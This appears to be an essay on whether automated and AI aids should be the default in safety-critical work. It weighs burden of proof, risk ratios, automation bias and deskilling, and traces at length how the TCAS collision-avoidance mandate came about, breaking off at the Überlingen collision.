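# Should AI assistance be the default in safety-critical work? The burden of proof between automated aids and unassisted people

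## What a default is, and who has to prove what

An automated aid is a system that warns, advises or acts to help a person do a safety-critical task, meaning one where a mistake can kill. Equipment on airliners tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and software can mark suspicious areas on a breast X-ray. An AI aid is one whose behaviour was learned or optimised from data or models instead of written entirely as rules by hand. When a new aid appears, someone has to decide whether everybody should work with it. Many people assume the aid must be proven first. Others answer that people working alone also make fatal mistakes, so working without the aid must be justified too.

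A hospital faces this question when its electronic records system comes with a sepsis alert. Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives, so a warning on every ward is appealing. The hospital can switch the alert on for everyone now or keep it off until someone has tested it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that hundreds of US hospitals were running the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers later tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

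Those figures describe the model by itself. Whether patients did better or worse with it switched on also depends on the unassisted baseline, which is how often people fail at the same task under the same conditions without the aid. An alert that misses most cases may still catch some that tired staff on a ward would miss. It may also overwhelm the staff with false alarms.

### How strong a default can be

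"On for everyone" covers several arrangements. The strongest is a legal requirement, such as the US rules that oblige larger airliners to carry TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. Without a legal requirement, a profession can still come to expect an aid as standard practice. A doctor who leaves it out then breaks no rule but will have to explain why if a patient dies. An aid can also be on unless someone switches it off, as when a hospital's IT department activates an alert across all wards. The weakest arrangement makes the aid available only on request.

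Moving along this scale changes who has to act and who has to explain. A busy nurse who never changes the settings gets the alert if it is on by default, and works without it if it is available only on request. If the law requires the alert, the nurse's own judgement about it no longer counts. It seems reasonable to want better evidence before requiring an aid by law than before offering it on request, because a person who can ignore a bad aid has some protection against it.

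### The rule for missing evidence

A default is the arrangement that applies unless someone gives a reason to depart from it. The burden of proof determines which side loses the argument when the evidence is missing or unclear. It hardly matters if a large, careful trial finds that an alert halves or doubles deaths. But it does matter for most new aids, because the evidence is usually still unclear when someone has to decide whether to use them.

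Suppose the only trial of a sepsis alert is too small to show whether the alert helps or harms patients. With the same evidence, a hospital will keep the alert off if it requires proof of benefit, but will keep it on if it expects critics to prove harm.

The burden of proof usually falls on whoever wants to change the default, but it doesn't have to. A hospital could switch the alert on for a year and announce that it will switch it off again unless the seller produces a proper comparison by then. The aid would be the default for that year, but the seller would still have the burden of proof.

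The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for governments, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The report covers the risks of general-purpose AI, where acting early mostly means restraint. With a safety aid, acting early means adopting it, so people who consider themselves cautious may worry about acting too soon or too late.

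### Measuring what an aid does

Aviation engineers put the effect of an aid into one number:

risk ratio = risk of the accident with the aid ÷ risk of the accident without it

A ratio below 1 means the aid helps on balance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of this ratio as an internationally accepted safety metric. In that version, the "accident" is a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

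The accidents that remain are of two kinds. Unresolved risk consists of accidents the aid fails to prevent, and induced risk consists of accidents that happen only because the aid was in use. In *ACAS safety studies*, a paper on airborne collision-avoidance systems, Carpenter (2004) quotes an expert panel's illustration from 1993. Out of 100 critical encounters between aircraft, such a system might resolve 93, fail to resolve 7 and create 4 new ones. That leaves 11, a risk ratio of 0.11, and the system caused more than a third of them. Carpenter warns against taking the figures as precise, because they were a compromise between several estimates and assumed that pilots follow the instructions accurately.

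Keeping the two parts separate is useful because they respond differently when people get better at the job. Fewer accidents without the aid means fewer for it to leave unresolved. Induced accidents need not fall at all. They depend, as Carpenter explains, on how often the aid meets situations that it handles badly and that would have been safe without it. So the ratio is better written as a sum:

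risk ratio = share of accidents left unresolved + (induced accidents ÷ accidents without the aid)

The ratio rises as the last figure shrinks. Carpenter remarked that a perfectly safe airspace would not need collision-avoidance equipment and might be better off without it, though he knew of no real airspace where he expected it to be useless.

### Four standards, and one aid that meets some of them

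An aid could be held to any of four standards. The first is a fixed accuracy threshold, which the aid must reach however well or badly people perform. Sánchez gives the example of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its reading. In a trial with 900 patients, it caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients, which met its pre-specified targets for the US Food and Drug Administration. The second standard, non-inferiority, requires a trial to show that the new method is worse than the old one by no more than a stated margin. The third, net benefit, requires fewer accidents with the aid than without it, including any the aid causes. The fourth, no new kind of harm, rules out an aid that causes accidents of a sort that could not have happened before, however many others it prevents.

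An invented example shows how far these can differ. A monitor checks patients for internal bleeding after surgery. In a trial of 40,000 patients, half have the monitor, and 200 patients in each half bleed. Staff miss 20 of the 200 bleeds without the monitor and 10 with it. Reviewers of those ten cases conclude that staff would have missed eight of them anyway. In the other two, a nurse had noticed a warning sign but let it go because the monitor gave no alert. On its own, the monitor flags 160 of the 200 bleeds.

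The risk ratio is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. Of that, 0.4 is unresolved and 0.1 is induced. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few events, and its 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 0.23 to 1.07.

| Standard | What the monitor has to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed accuracy threshold | It flags at least 90% of bleeds | Fails, at 80% |
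| Non-inferiority | The interval for the risk ratio stays below 1.25 | Passes, at 1.07 |
| Net benefit | The interval for the risk ratio stays below 1 | Fails, at 1.07 |
| No new kind of harm | No nurse drops a correct suspicion because of it | Fails, with two cases |

A trial five times as large, with the same proportions, would narrow the interval to between 0.36 and 0.70, and the monitor would then meet the net-benefit standard. With those proportions, it would still fail the fixed threshold and the ban on new harms, however large the trial.

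The net-benefit row is also where the burden of proof determines whether the monitor is used. If the monitor's supporters carry the burden, it stays off, because an interval that reaches 1.07 doesn't rule out a ratio above 1. If its opponents carry it, they have to show that the ratio is above 1, and an interval that starts at 0.23 is far from showing that.

The fixed threshold looks like the wrong test here because it treats the monitor as if it worked alone. That makes sense for the eye-screening system, but much less for a monitor that helps staff. The monitor flags 80% of bleeds and unaided staff find 90%, but together they find 95%. The joint-reliability argument for imperfect AI depends on such an improvement being possible. The ban on new harms is harder to dismiss. Taken strictly, it would rule out almost anything that influences people's decisions. But the two patients the monitor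 harmed are not among the twelve it saved, and it is fair to ask what anyone owes them.

Even a convincing net benefit may not carry over to another hospital. Suppose staff at a second hospital miss only 2 bleeds in 20,000 operations without the monitor. With it, 40% of those misses remain, or 0.8 on average, but the monitor still misleads a nurse twice, which adds 2 more. Missed bleeds rise from 2 to 2.8, a risk ratio of 1.4. With these figures, the monitor breaks even where unassisted staff miss a little over 3 bleeds in 20,000 operations, so a hospital needs to know its own unassisted miss rate before it can apply the trial result.

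The ratio also leaves out harms other than the accident it counts. Nuisance alerts, warnings given when there is no real danger, take up attention. Katz and colleagues argue for keeping them rare because they can cause fatigue and distrust among pilots.

### What aids do to the people who use them

The two nurses who did not act on a warning sign showed automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong or to miss what it does not flag. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. The paper concludes that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. It also discusses a military case in which people did harm by distrusting the automation, so people can trust automation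 too little as well as too much.

The effect of AI advice depends heavily on whether the advice is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review from September 2026, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. Whether the gains outweigh the losses in a hospital depends on how often the advice is wrong on its own wards, which a simulation cannot measure.

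The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, requiring providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this places the duty on the provider, although training, motivation and the organisation of work also contribute to the bias, and whoever deploys the system largely controls those.

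Deskilling is a slower effect, in which people who regularly use an aid become less able to do the work without it. It causes harm only when the aid breaks down or can't handle a case, and the person who has to take over is out of practice.

### The case for assistance as the default

The simplest argument against waiting is that people may die because of the delay. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people in the United States every year. If the invented monitor really halves missed bleeds, then in a health service with 100,000 operations a year, 50 patients go without an early warning for each year of delay. The argument is weak because it assumes a ratio of 0.5, and the purpose of the delay is to find out whether the true ratio is worse. Still, a decision-maker whose best estimate is a substantial benefit needs a reason to act as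 though there were none.

Supporters add that people weigh the two kinds of mistake unequally. Carpenter observes that an authority that mandates collision-avoidance equipment will probably have to answer the charge one day that the equipment caused a collision. An authority that declines will face the charge that it allowed a preventable collision, which he expects to be more likely and to come sooner. Yet officials may well worry more about the first charge. Psychologists call this omission bias, which means preferring a harmful outcome that results from doing nothing to a less harmful one that results from an action.

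A related error is status quo bias, which *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one of the paper's examples, researchers asked two groups of California electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. It is unlikely that each group already happened to have the service that suited it.

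Bostrom and Ord propose a test for anyone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad. If that person thinks that changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad, they have to explain why the present value cannot be improved on, because few of the values a quantity might take are local optima. Bostrom and Ord devised the test for proposals to raise human intelligence, but it applies readily to automated aids. A surgeon who opposes the bleeding monitor probably would not want to remove the ward's existing heart-rate alarms either, and would then have to explain why the present amount of automation is the right one.

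Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs can justify staying put, as can risk if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They offer a second test for the objection about transition costs, which can be adapted here. Suppose a ward loses staff and installs the monitor to stop missed bleeds from rising. Later the staff return and, with the monitor still in place, missed bleeds are about to fall below the old level. If nobody would remove the monitor to bring them back up, the old level had no special merit.

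Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord leave the burden of proof unclear, overlook one way of meeting it, and apply the reversal test too widely. The test also fits automated aids imperfectly. It relies on a quantity that can be raised or lowered a little, whereas many aids are a single yes-or-no purchase, and removing a familiar alarm is not the exact opposite of adding an unfamiliar one. Even when the test exposes a lazy objection to an aid, it does not replace the missing trial.

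### The case against

An automated aid repeats the same mistake wherever it is used, while individual clinicians make different mistakes that a colleague can often catch. Sánchez describes a commercial program that selected patients for extra care using past spending as a stand-in for illness. Because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, the program overlooked many of them. In the researchers' simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. No doctor seeing one patient at a time could have noticed the pattern. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. However, if someone finds a flaw in a shared program, one correction can fix it for everyone who uses it.

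Defaults are also hard to undo. Hospitals cut staffing and write procedures around an aid, and status quo bias, which once favoured working without the aid, then favours keeping it. Universal use removes the comparison group too. Carpenter points out that once all aircraft carry the equipment, nobody can count the collisions it prevented, so the case for it has to rest on modelling from before its introduction. This seems a good reason to run the comparison early, while some people still work unassisted.

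Another objection to putting the burden of proof on critics is that it would reward sellers for avoiding rigorous tests. Sellers know their product best but have the least to gain from such tests, and critics often lack the data they would need. The sepsis model, for example, spread to hundreds of hospitals before outsiders measured its performance. Sánchez adds that researchers usually design trials large enough to detect benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm, so a lack of strong evidence of harm should not count as evidence of safety.

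Finally, some fear that using AI aids erodes people's skills, but the evidence so far conflicts. In four Polish centres, the rate at which experienced doctors found precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after an AI aid came into routine use. This before-and-after comparison covered a few months, and other changes could explain the drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of such an aid and found no significant loss after it was removed. Any loss of skill would also distort later comparisons. A trial that begins years after adoption would compare the aid with people whose unassisted performance it has already lowered, so the aid would look better than it would have at the start.

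## How collision-avoidance equipment became compulsory in airliners

In the United States, airliners with more than 30 passenger seats have had to carry collision-avoidance equipment called TCAS since 30 December 1993. It warns the crew directly, without relying on air traffic controllers on the ground. No trial had shown by then that TCAS prevents collisions, because airliners collided too rarely for a trial to measure a difference. Regulators relied instead on models, test flights and their knowledge of several accidents.

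### Three collisions and a choice of design

On 30 June 1956, a Trans World Airlines Super Constellation and a United Airlines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, investigators found that clouds had left the crews little time to see each other, that both crews were busy showing passengers the view, and that air traffic advisories were inadequate. US airlines were already interested in a cockpit warning device, and they put more effort into it after the accident. According to *FAA's Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (GAO, 1988), a briefing by the audit agency of the US Congress, they wanted a backup to the controllers and some protection where no controller was watching.

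By the 1970s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had three commercial devices to test. Each could detect only aircraft that carried the same device, and no aircraft yet did. The FAA's own design used transponders, radio units that answer a radar signal with a code. Over 100,000 aircraft, about 65% of the US fleet, already had one. Harman (1989), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, concedes that a system with its own transponder would have been easier to design, but every aircraft would have needed a new unit. The FAA chose the transponder design in 1976. An airline that bought it would get some protection at once, whatever other owners did.

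Two more accidents made the choice look sensible. In September 1978, a Pacific Southwest Boeing 727 hit a Cessna 172 near San Diego. In 1986, an Aeromexico airliner and a small aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people, according to FlightGlobal. Katz and colleagues trace the US requirement to these two collisions. Because both involved small aircraft, a device that detected only aircraft carrying the same device would have been useless unless private owners had bought it too.

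Such accidents were still rare. GAO counted 329 mid-air collisions in US airspace from 1975 to 1986, with 777 deaths, but 290 of the collisions involved only private and other non-airline aircraft. Large airliners had been in only two mid-air collisions in 15 years, according to *Safer Skies with TCAS* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1989), a study by Congress's technology advisers.

### How TCAS chooses an instruction

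A TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders around it every five seconds, or every second when another aircraft may be a threat. The time a reply takes to arrive gives the distance, and the reply usually contains the other aircraft's altitude. In a simplified description by Katz and colleagues, the computer next assumes that both aircraft will keep their present velocity and calculates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be then.

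The time left before two aircraft meet is more informative than the distance between them. Two aircraft six nautical miles apart have 30 seconds left if they are closing at 720 knots, and 90 seconds if they are closing at 240. With about 40 seconds left, the crew receives a traffic alert, which helps them find the other aircraft by eye. If the danger persists, they receive a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the threshold for an RA as 20 to 30 seconds, depending on altitude. TCAS cannot issue an RA against an aircraft that does not report its altitude, because the computer cannot calculate whether the crew should pass above or below it.

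The computer chooses the RA in two steps. It first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical space between the aircraft at their closest point. It then tests the possible instructions in that direction and issues the weakest one that leaves enough space.

In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft need 400 feet of separation, and descending gives more than climbing. The computer compares four instructions: limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, do not climb, descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and descend at 2,500 feet per minute. The pilot hears the instruction to descend at 1,500, because it is the weakest that achieves 400 feet. A stronger instruction would take the aircraft further than necessary from the path its controller expects.

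The distance between the aircraft depends on how quickly the pilot reacts. Suppose, as an invented example, that both aircraft are flying level, the other one is 50 feet higher, and they will be closest in 25 seconds. According to Carpenter, the usual assumption is that the pilot responds after five seconds, with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. At 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft could then descend or climb about 460 feet in the time available. Descending would leave about 510 feet between the two aircraft and climbing about 410, so the computer selects a descent. Each further second of delay reduces the separation by 25 feet. If the pilot reacts after ten seconds, the separation is about 385 feet, which is less than the required 400.

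If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems must not instruct them both to climb or both to descend. Each aircraft has a transponder with a unique address, and the system with the lower address selects its instruction first. It then sends the other system a message, either "do not climb" or "do not descend", and that system selects from the instructions that remain. Engineers wrote all these rules by hand, so TCAS is an automated aid but not an AI aid. The logic of its successor, ACAS X, comes from numerical optimisation.

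### What the models predicted

The MITRE Corporation made the first estimates of the benefit in two safety studies it completed for the FAA in 1983 and 1985. Carpenter had lost the originals and described them partly from memory, but surviving committee papers confirm the results. MITRE's analysts asked what would have to go wrong for a near mid-air collision to happen. They broke each failure down into smaller events, such as a missing transponder, until they could estimate a probability for each, and then combined the probabilities.

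TCAS was predicted to cut the risk of a near mid-air collision to 24.9% of its level without the equipment. Most of the remaining risk came from aircraft that did not report their altitude. If all aircraft reported it, the figure would fall to 5.3%, including 1.8% that TCAS itself would cause. Much of the predicted benefit therefore depended on equipment in other aircraft, and in 1988 the FAA required altitude-reporting transponders in busy airspace.

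These figures came into dispute between 1987 and 1989. British researchers had simulated what TCAS would have done in real encounters recorded by radar, and their results seemed to contradict MITRE's, especially where controllers were directing the traffic closely. MITRE had assumed that an aircraft is as likely to level off when another is close by as when it is alone. That is doubtful under tight control, because a controller may clear an aircraft to climb to a level just below another one and stop there. A computer that assumes a constant velocity will project the climb into the aircraft above, and may give an instruction that disrupts a safe arrangement. MITRE had looked for this problem in 641 aircraft-hours of recordings and found no harm, but a sample that small would probably reveal the problem only if it were common.

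According to Carpenter, the radar simulations may have produced risk ratios as high as 4, which would mean that TCAS quadrupled the danger. But that figure would have come from counting encounters in which aircraft passed as much as 400 feet and two nautical miles apart. An aid can increase the number of such encounters while reducing collisions. Carpenter still accepts that MITRE's assumptions were too simple, but considers the rest of its work sound.

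The designers changed the logic to deal with the problem. In 1989 an expert panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, agreed that TCAS would significantly reduce collisions. The panel relied on simulations in which pilots promptly followed TCAS instructions, on field trials, and on the MITRE studies that had been in dispute.

TCAS would never have passed if the FAA had insisted on proof from counting collisions, because collisions were too rare. ACASA, a later European study, assumed that without TCAS there would be three collisions in every 100 million flying hours. United Airlines' 1988 trial of TCAS lasted 2,066 flying hours. At the rate ACASA assumed, a trial would need to be about 16,000 times as long before anyone could expect to see one collision in aircraft without the equipment.

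### Congress decides first

The US Congress acted before the dispute ended. On 30 December 1987, the President signed an Act that gave the FAA 18 months to certify TCAS and a further 30 months, until the end of 1991, to have it installed on every airliner with more than 30 passenger seats. Congress cited the number of near mid-air collisions and said that TCAS showed promise of reducing the threat.

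The FAA put this into effect in January 1989 with a rule titled *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (FAA, 1989). Commenters had asked it to wait for the results of the airline trials. United had finished its trial, in which two aircraft received 933 traffic alerts and 68 resolution advisories, but Northwest had not yet reported its results. The FAA replied that any fundamental problem would have shown up early, and that the Act did not allow a later date anyway. The first answer is weak, because a trial with two aircraft can show that the equipment runs and that pilots can work with it, but can hardly show what happens when two aircraft with TCAS meet.

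Federal agencies normally had to show that a regulation's benefits outweighed its costs, but in the rule the FAA reasoned that Congress had in effect already decided the matter. The agency still estimated that TCAS would cost the large airlines $563 million over 15 years, in discounted 1987 dollars. Over the same period, it expected between two and seven collisions involving large aircraft. It valued avoiding two at $207 million and avoiding seven at $724 million.

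At about $103 million per collision, the rule had to prevent six collisions to pay for itself. Some of the benefit was also due to the transponder requirement, and the FAA could not say how much. The FAA added that the rule would support public confidence in flying, but it had not tried to put a value on this. The Act did not require the FAA to prove a net financial gain, which it could easily have failed to do on these numbers.

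James Pope, a commenter who supported a rival device, argued that the FAA had been too slow and alleged that 770 people had died in preventable collisions while it was developing TCAS. The FAA answered that GAO had investigated the allegations twice and found them baseless. Pope's figure is close to GAO's count of deaths in all mid-air collisions from 1975 to 1986, and most of those collisions involved no airliner. The rival device could have saved that many people only if thousands of private aircraft had carried it.

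The rule required crews to keep TCAS switched on but did not require them to follow its resolution advisories (RAs). One manufacturer had asked for a standard mandatory response, which the FAA thought neither necessary nor appropriate. The FAA also refused to promise pilots immunity for following or ignoring an RA, because the pilot in command remains responsible for the aircraft.

### A slower timetable, and a fault that two aircraft could not reveal

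When J. Lynn Helms, then head of the FAA, announced the TCAS programme in 1981, he planned to introduce it gradually: "First we're going to crawl with TCAS, then walk, then jog, then run." The Office of Technology Assessment warned in February 1989 that the Act left no time for a stage between limited and widespread use. No more than two airliners with TCAS had ever been flying at once, and the latest version of the software had not yet flown at all. Airlines had good reason to delay buying it in case the design changed. As a result, the share of the fleet with TCAS might go from under 10% to over 80% within a year, and a serious fault that appeared after that would be in most of the fleet.

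The Office did not want to delay the start, but it proposed that airlines equip only 15% to 30% of the fleet by the end of 1990, study how those aircraft, their pilots and the controllers worked together, and equip the rest later. Its precedent was a 1974 FAA rule that gave airlines one year to install a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The early units gave so many false alarms that pilots lost confidence in them, and the FAA had to extend the deadline. Yet accidents of that kind fell steeply, so the episode supports an early mandate about as well as a cautious one.

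Congress took much of this advice. It passed a second Act that set a new schedule and required the FAA to evaluate TCAS in service (*Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) Transition Program*). The FAA then phased in the installations and moved the final deadline from the end of 1991 to 30 December 1993 (Federal Register, 1994). The NTSB, which investigates US accidents, supported the phased approach and considered the early operating problems typical of new equipment.

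During the international evaluation of TCAS from 1989 to 1993, two equipped aircraft came close to each other about once a month after one pilot followed the resolution advisory (RA) and the other followed the controller. Theoretical analysis then showed that the same thing could happen even when both pilots obeyed their RAs. The designers revised the logic, and the FAA made the new version, 6.04A, compulsory. The small trials could not have found this problem, because such an encounter would almost never have occurred with only two equipped aircraft in the air. Finding it therefore seems a clear gain from installing TCAS in stages and watching the results.

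### The rest of the world

ICAO's panel recommended international standards for collision-avoidance equipment in November 1993. The equipment became compulsory worldwide in two stages. Turbine-engined aeroplanes weighing more than 15,000 kg at take-off, or authorised to carry more than 30 passengers, had to have it by 1 January 2003. The limits dropped to 5,700 kg or 19 passengers on 1 January 2005.

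Carpenter remarks that official interest in collision avoidance swung between neglect and extreme urgency, and that the urgency followed collisions. India required the equipment by 1999 after a collision there in 1996. The US armed forces required it after losing an aircraft in a collision off Namibia in 1997. Carpenter considers Europe the exception because its mandate came from a considered process rather than in reaction to an accident. European states agreed their policy in 1995, with deadlines in 2000 for larger aircraft and 2005 for smaller ones.

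Chabert and Arino (2002) estimate in *ACAS Safety Study* that Europe's second stage, which extended the requirement to smaller aircraft, would lower the overall risk ratio from 0.299 to 0.242. The aircraft newly required to carry the equipment would benefit most. Their own collision risk would fall to less than a third of its previous level, even if one pilot in five ignored the resolution advisories (RAs).

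American law had originally required collision-avoidance equipment based on the number of passenger seats, so cargo aircraft of any size were exempt. The FAA closed this gap with *Collision Avoidance Systems* (FAA, 2003), which based the requirement on weight. If the original rule had been meant only to prevent collisions, there would have been little reason to exempt freighters the size of airliners.

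### How large the benefit is

Carpenter puts most published risk ratios between 0.01 and 0.3. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. Some tested only the logic, assuming that the equipment tracks the other aircraft and that the pilot responds exactly as intended. Others covered the whole system, including missing equipment and human error. A whole-system study that Britain's air traffic service commissioned in 1993 gave the highest figure in the table.

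| Estimate | What it assumes | Risk ratio | Part caused by TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE, 1980s | Whole system, all aircraft report altitude | 0.053 | 0.018 |
| ICAO panel, 1993 | Pilots respond accurately, one aircraft has TCAS | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| British study, 1995 | Whole system, with human error | 0.355 | Not stated |
| ACASA, 2002 | Logic only, one aircraft has TCAS | 0.229 | 0.137 |
| ACASA, 2002 | Logic only, both have TCAS | 0.033 | 0.022 |
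| ACASA, 2002 | Whole system in European airspace | 0.299 | 0.045 |
| Katz and colleagues | One aircraft has TCAS | About 0.125 | Not stated |
| Katz and colleagues | Both have TCAS and respond | About 0.016 | Not stated |

The last two rows show modelling results that Katz and colleagues cite, in which TCAS cuts the risk about 8-fold when one aircraft has it and about 62-fold when both have it and respond. On those figures, an airline that equips its fleet also protects other airlines' aircraft. This is an argument for making TCAS compulsory that would not apply to a device that protected only the aircraft carrying it.

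The ACASA figures are less favourable. When only one aircraft has TCAS, the logic adds new collision risk equal to 0.137 of the original risk and fails to prevent 0.092, so TCAS causes more than half of the remaining collisions. Induced risk across the whole system is much lower, at 0.045, because that figure includes aircraft without TCAS and pilots who ignore it. They benefit less from the equipment, but it cannot lead them into a collision.

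In all these estimates, TCAS prevents many more collisions than it causes. The size of the effect varies, and the estimates are not independent, since the later studies were partly based on MITRE's approach. Carpenter adds that the best methods are very sensitive to the assumed rate of collisions without TCAS, which nobody knows well.

### Fewer collisions, with no promise about any one of them

According to Carpenter, the safety case for TCAS rests on evidence that it would reduce the number of collisions. Very few of the studies tried to show that the remaining risk was below a particular level, or that TCAS works in every case. This is the net-benefit standard, one of the four that an aid might have to meet. Regulators knew that TCAS would cause some collisions, so they cannot have required it to introduce no new kinds of harm.

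In 1989, ICAO's panel set fixed upper limits on the collisions that TCAS could leave unresolved or induce, both as a share of the existing risk and, in the long term, as absolute rates. TCAS never met them. The panel dropped the limits in 1993 as not useful, because TCAS's performance depends so much on how each region manages its traffic that the limits constrained the airspace more than the equipment.

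That argument has some merit, because a risk ratio depends on where the equipment is used as well as on its design. Still, the panel abandoned a test that its preferred system was failing, and a sceptic could fairly ask what result would have counted against TCAS. ICAO partly answered that question in 1997, when it adopted limits for the logic alone under stated assumptions. A new design must reduce collisions to 0.18 of the original number when the other aircraft has no TCAS, and to 0.04 when both have it and respond. But ICAO based these limits on the performance of the latest version of TCAS, with a small margin, so that version was bound to pass.

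The risk that an RA may steer an aircraft away from one threat and towards a third aircraft remained unmeasured. ACASA searched six months of radar data for such cases and found only two encounters that offered useful guidance. From this very weak evidence, it put the risk of an induced collision in encounters with several aircraft at less than 1.5 per 100 million flying hours. That upper limit is hardly reassuring, because it is half the collision rate ACASA had assumed for a world without TCAS. Experts expect the true risk to be far smaller, since TCAS would also act in the second encounter, and Carpenter sees no reason to doubt them. They may well be right, but TCAS became compulsory before anyone had shown this.

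Carpenter complains that improvements to TCAS faced a harsher test than TCAS itself. For any change to the logic, someone can find a situation in which it makes things worse, and reviewers tended to give such cases too much weight, even when the change would help more often than it harmed. By then TCAS was the default, and the burden of proof had moved to anyone who wanted to change it.

### No credit for the layer beneath

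ICAO began the operational evaluation of TCAS in November 1989 on the condition that authorities not consider whether aircraft carry it when they decide what air traffic services an area needs. Controllers must also use the same procedures for aircraft with and without it. Controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and air traffic control has to be safe enough without TCAS, which is a backup for when that control fails.

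Without such a rule, the benefit could easily disappear. Suppose TCAS prevents 70% of the collisions that would otherwise happen. An air traffic service that counted on it could then let its own failures roughly triple and still have no more collisions than before TCAS. Passengers would be no safer, and they would now depend on TCAS. The rule excludes some extra traffic that the two layers together might handle safely, but it also means that a fault in TCAS does not make an adequate air traffic service inadequate.

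The rule also determines how authorities judge a change in air traffic procedures. According to Carpenter, they must first show that the change is safe without TCAS. Then they check whether TCAS would still reduce collisions under the new procedures. If it would not, they should switch TCAS off there and keep the change, because it would be irrational to give up a safe improvement to keep a backup.

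In January 2002, Europe halved the minimum vertical distance between aircraft flying at about 29,000 to 41,000 feet, from 2,000 feet to 1,000, to make room for more traffic. Earlier studies had estimated the overall benefit of TCAS only for the old spacing, so Chabert and Arino recalculated the risk ratios for the new spacing. They used 840 encounters from simulations of air traffic control at those altitudes because the original radar recordings had supplied only 26.

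## How TCAS has performed since, and what is replacing it

Katz and colleagues estimate that mid-air collisions involving jet airliners now occur about once every 650 million flight hours, a rate nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. With traffic now above 75 million hours a year, that is about one collision every nine years. Many people in aviation give TCAS part of the credit, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed because radar, transponders and alerts for controllers all improved over the same period.

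ACASA, the European study, assumed three collisions per 100 million flying hours without TCAS. Its risk ratio of 0.299 implies that TCAS would reduce that rate to about 0.9. The present worldwide rate is about 0.15, roughly a sixth of that. TCAS may work better than ACASA estimated, or collisions without it may have been rarer than ACASA assumed. The gap may also exist because worldwide jet traffic differs from the European traffic that ACASA studied. Comparing the forecast with the present rate can't show which explanation is correct.

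### Reading a collision after the mandate

Carpenter illustrates the difficulty by imagining an airspace that regularly has ten collisions a year. TCAS is introduced with a risk ratio of 0.1, and the next year there is one collision. Even if TCAS caused that collision, anyone can see that there were nine fewer than usual. In real airspace, collisions were already too rare for such a drop to be visible. Because every large airliner now carries TCAS, any collision that does occur is likely to involve it. Investigators can then ask only whether TCAS could have done better, and in most cases it could have.

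In the same example, Carpenter supposes that TCAS is as likely to have caused a remaining collision as to have failed to prevent it. A regulator that mandates TCAS would then have to answer for one collision caused by the equipment every two years. A regulator that declines to mandate it would have ten collisions a year and would have to answer for the 9.5 that TCAS would have prevented on average, which is 19 times as many.

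Blaming a collision on TCAS takes different evidence from blaming it on the lack of TCAS. If a TCAS instruction led the crew into the other aircraft, the cockpit recorder contains that instruction. Victims' families have to rely on models to argue that TCAS would have prevented a collision when it was not on board.

Carpenter's reasoning could excuse any accident, because every new collision can be counted among those expected to remain with TCAS. Simulations based on radar recordings, like the British ones of the 1980s, partly solve this problem. Engineers still have to assume how the pilots would have flown without an instruction, but anyone who doubts the assumption can change it and rerun the encounter.

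### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter, both equipped with TCAS, collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, many of them schoolchildren.

The two aircraft had been flying level at 36,000 feet. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of the ground-based warning system. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued a resolution advisory (RA) to each crew, telling the Tupolev to climb and the freighter to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, who repeated the instruction to descend, while the freighter's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided about 1,100 feet below their original altitude.

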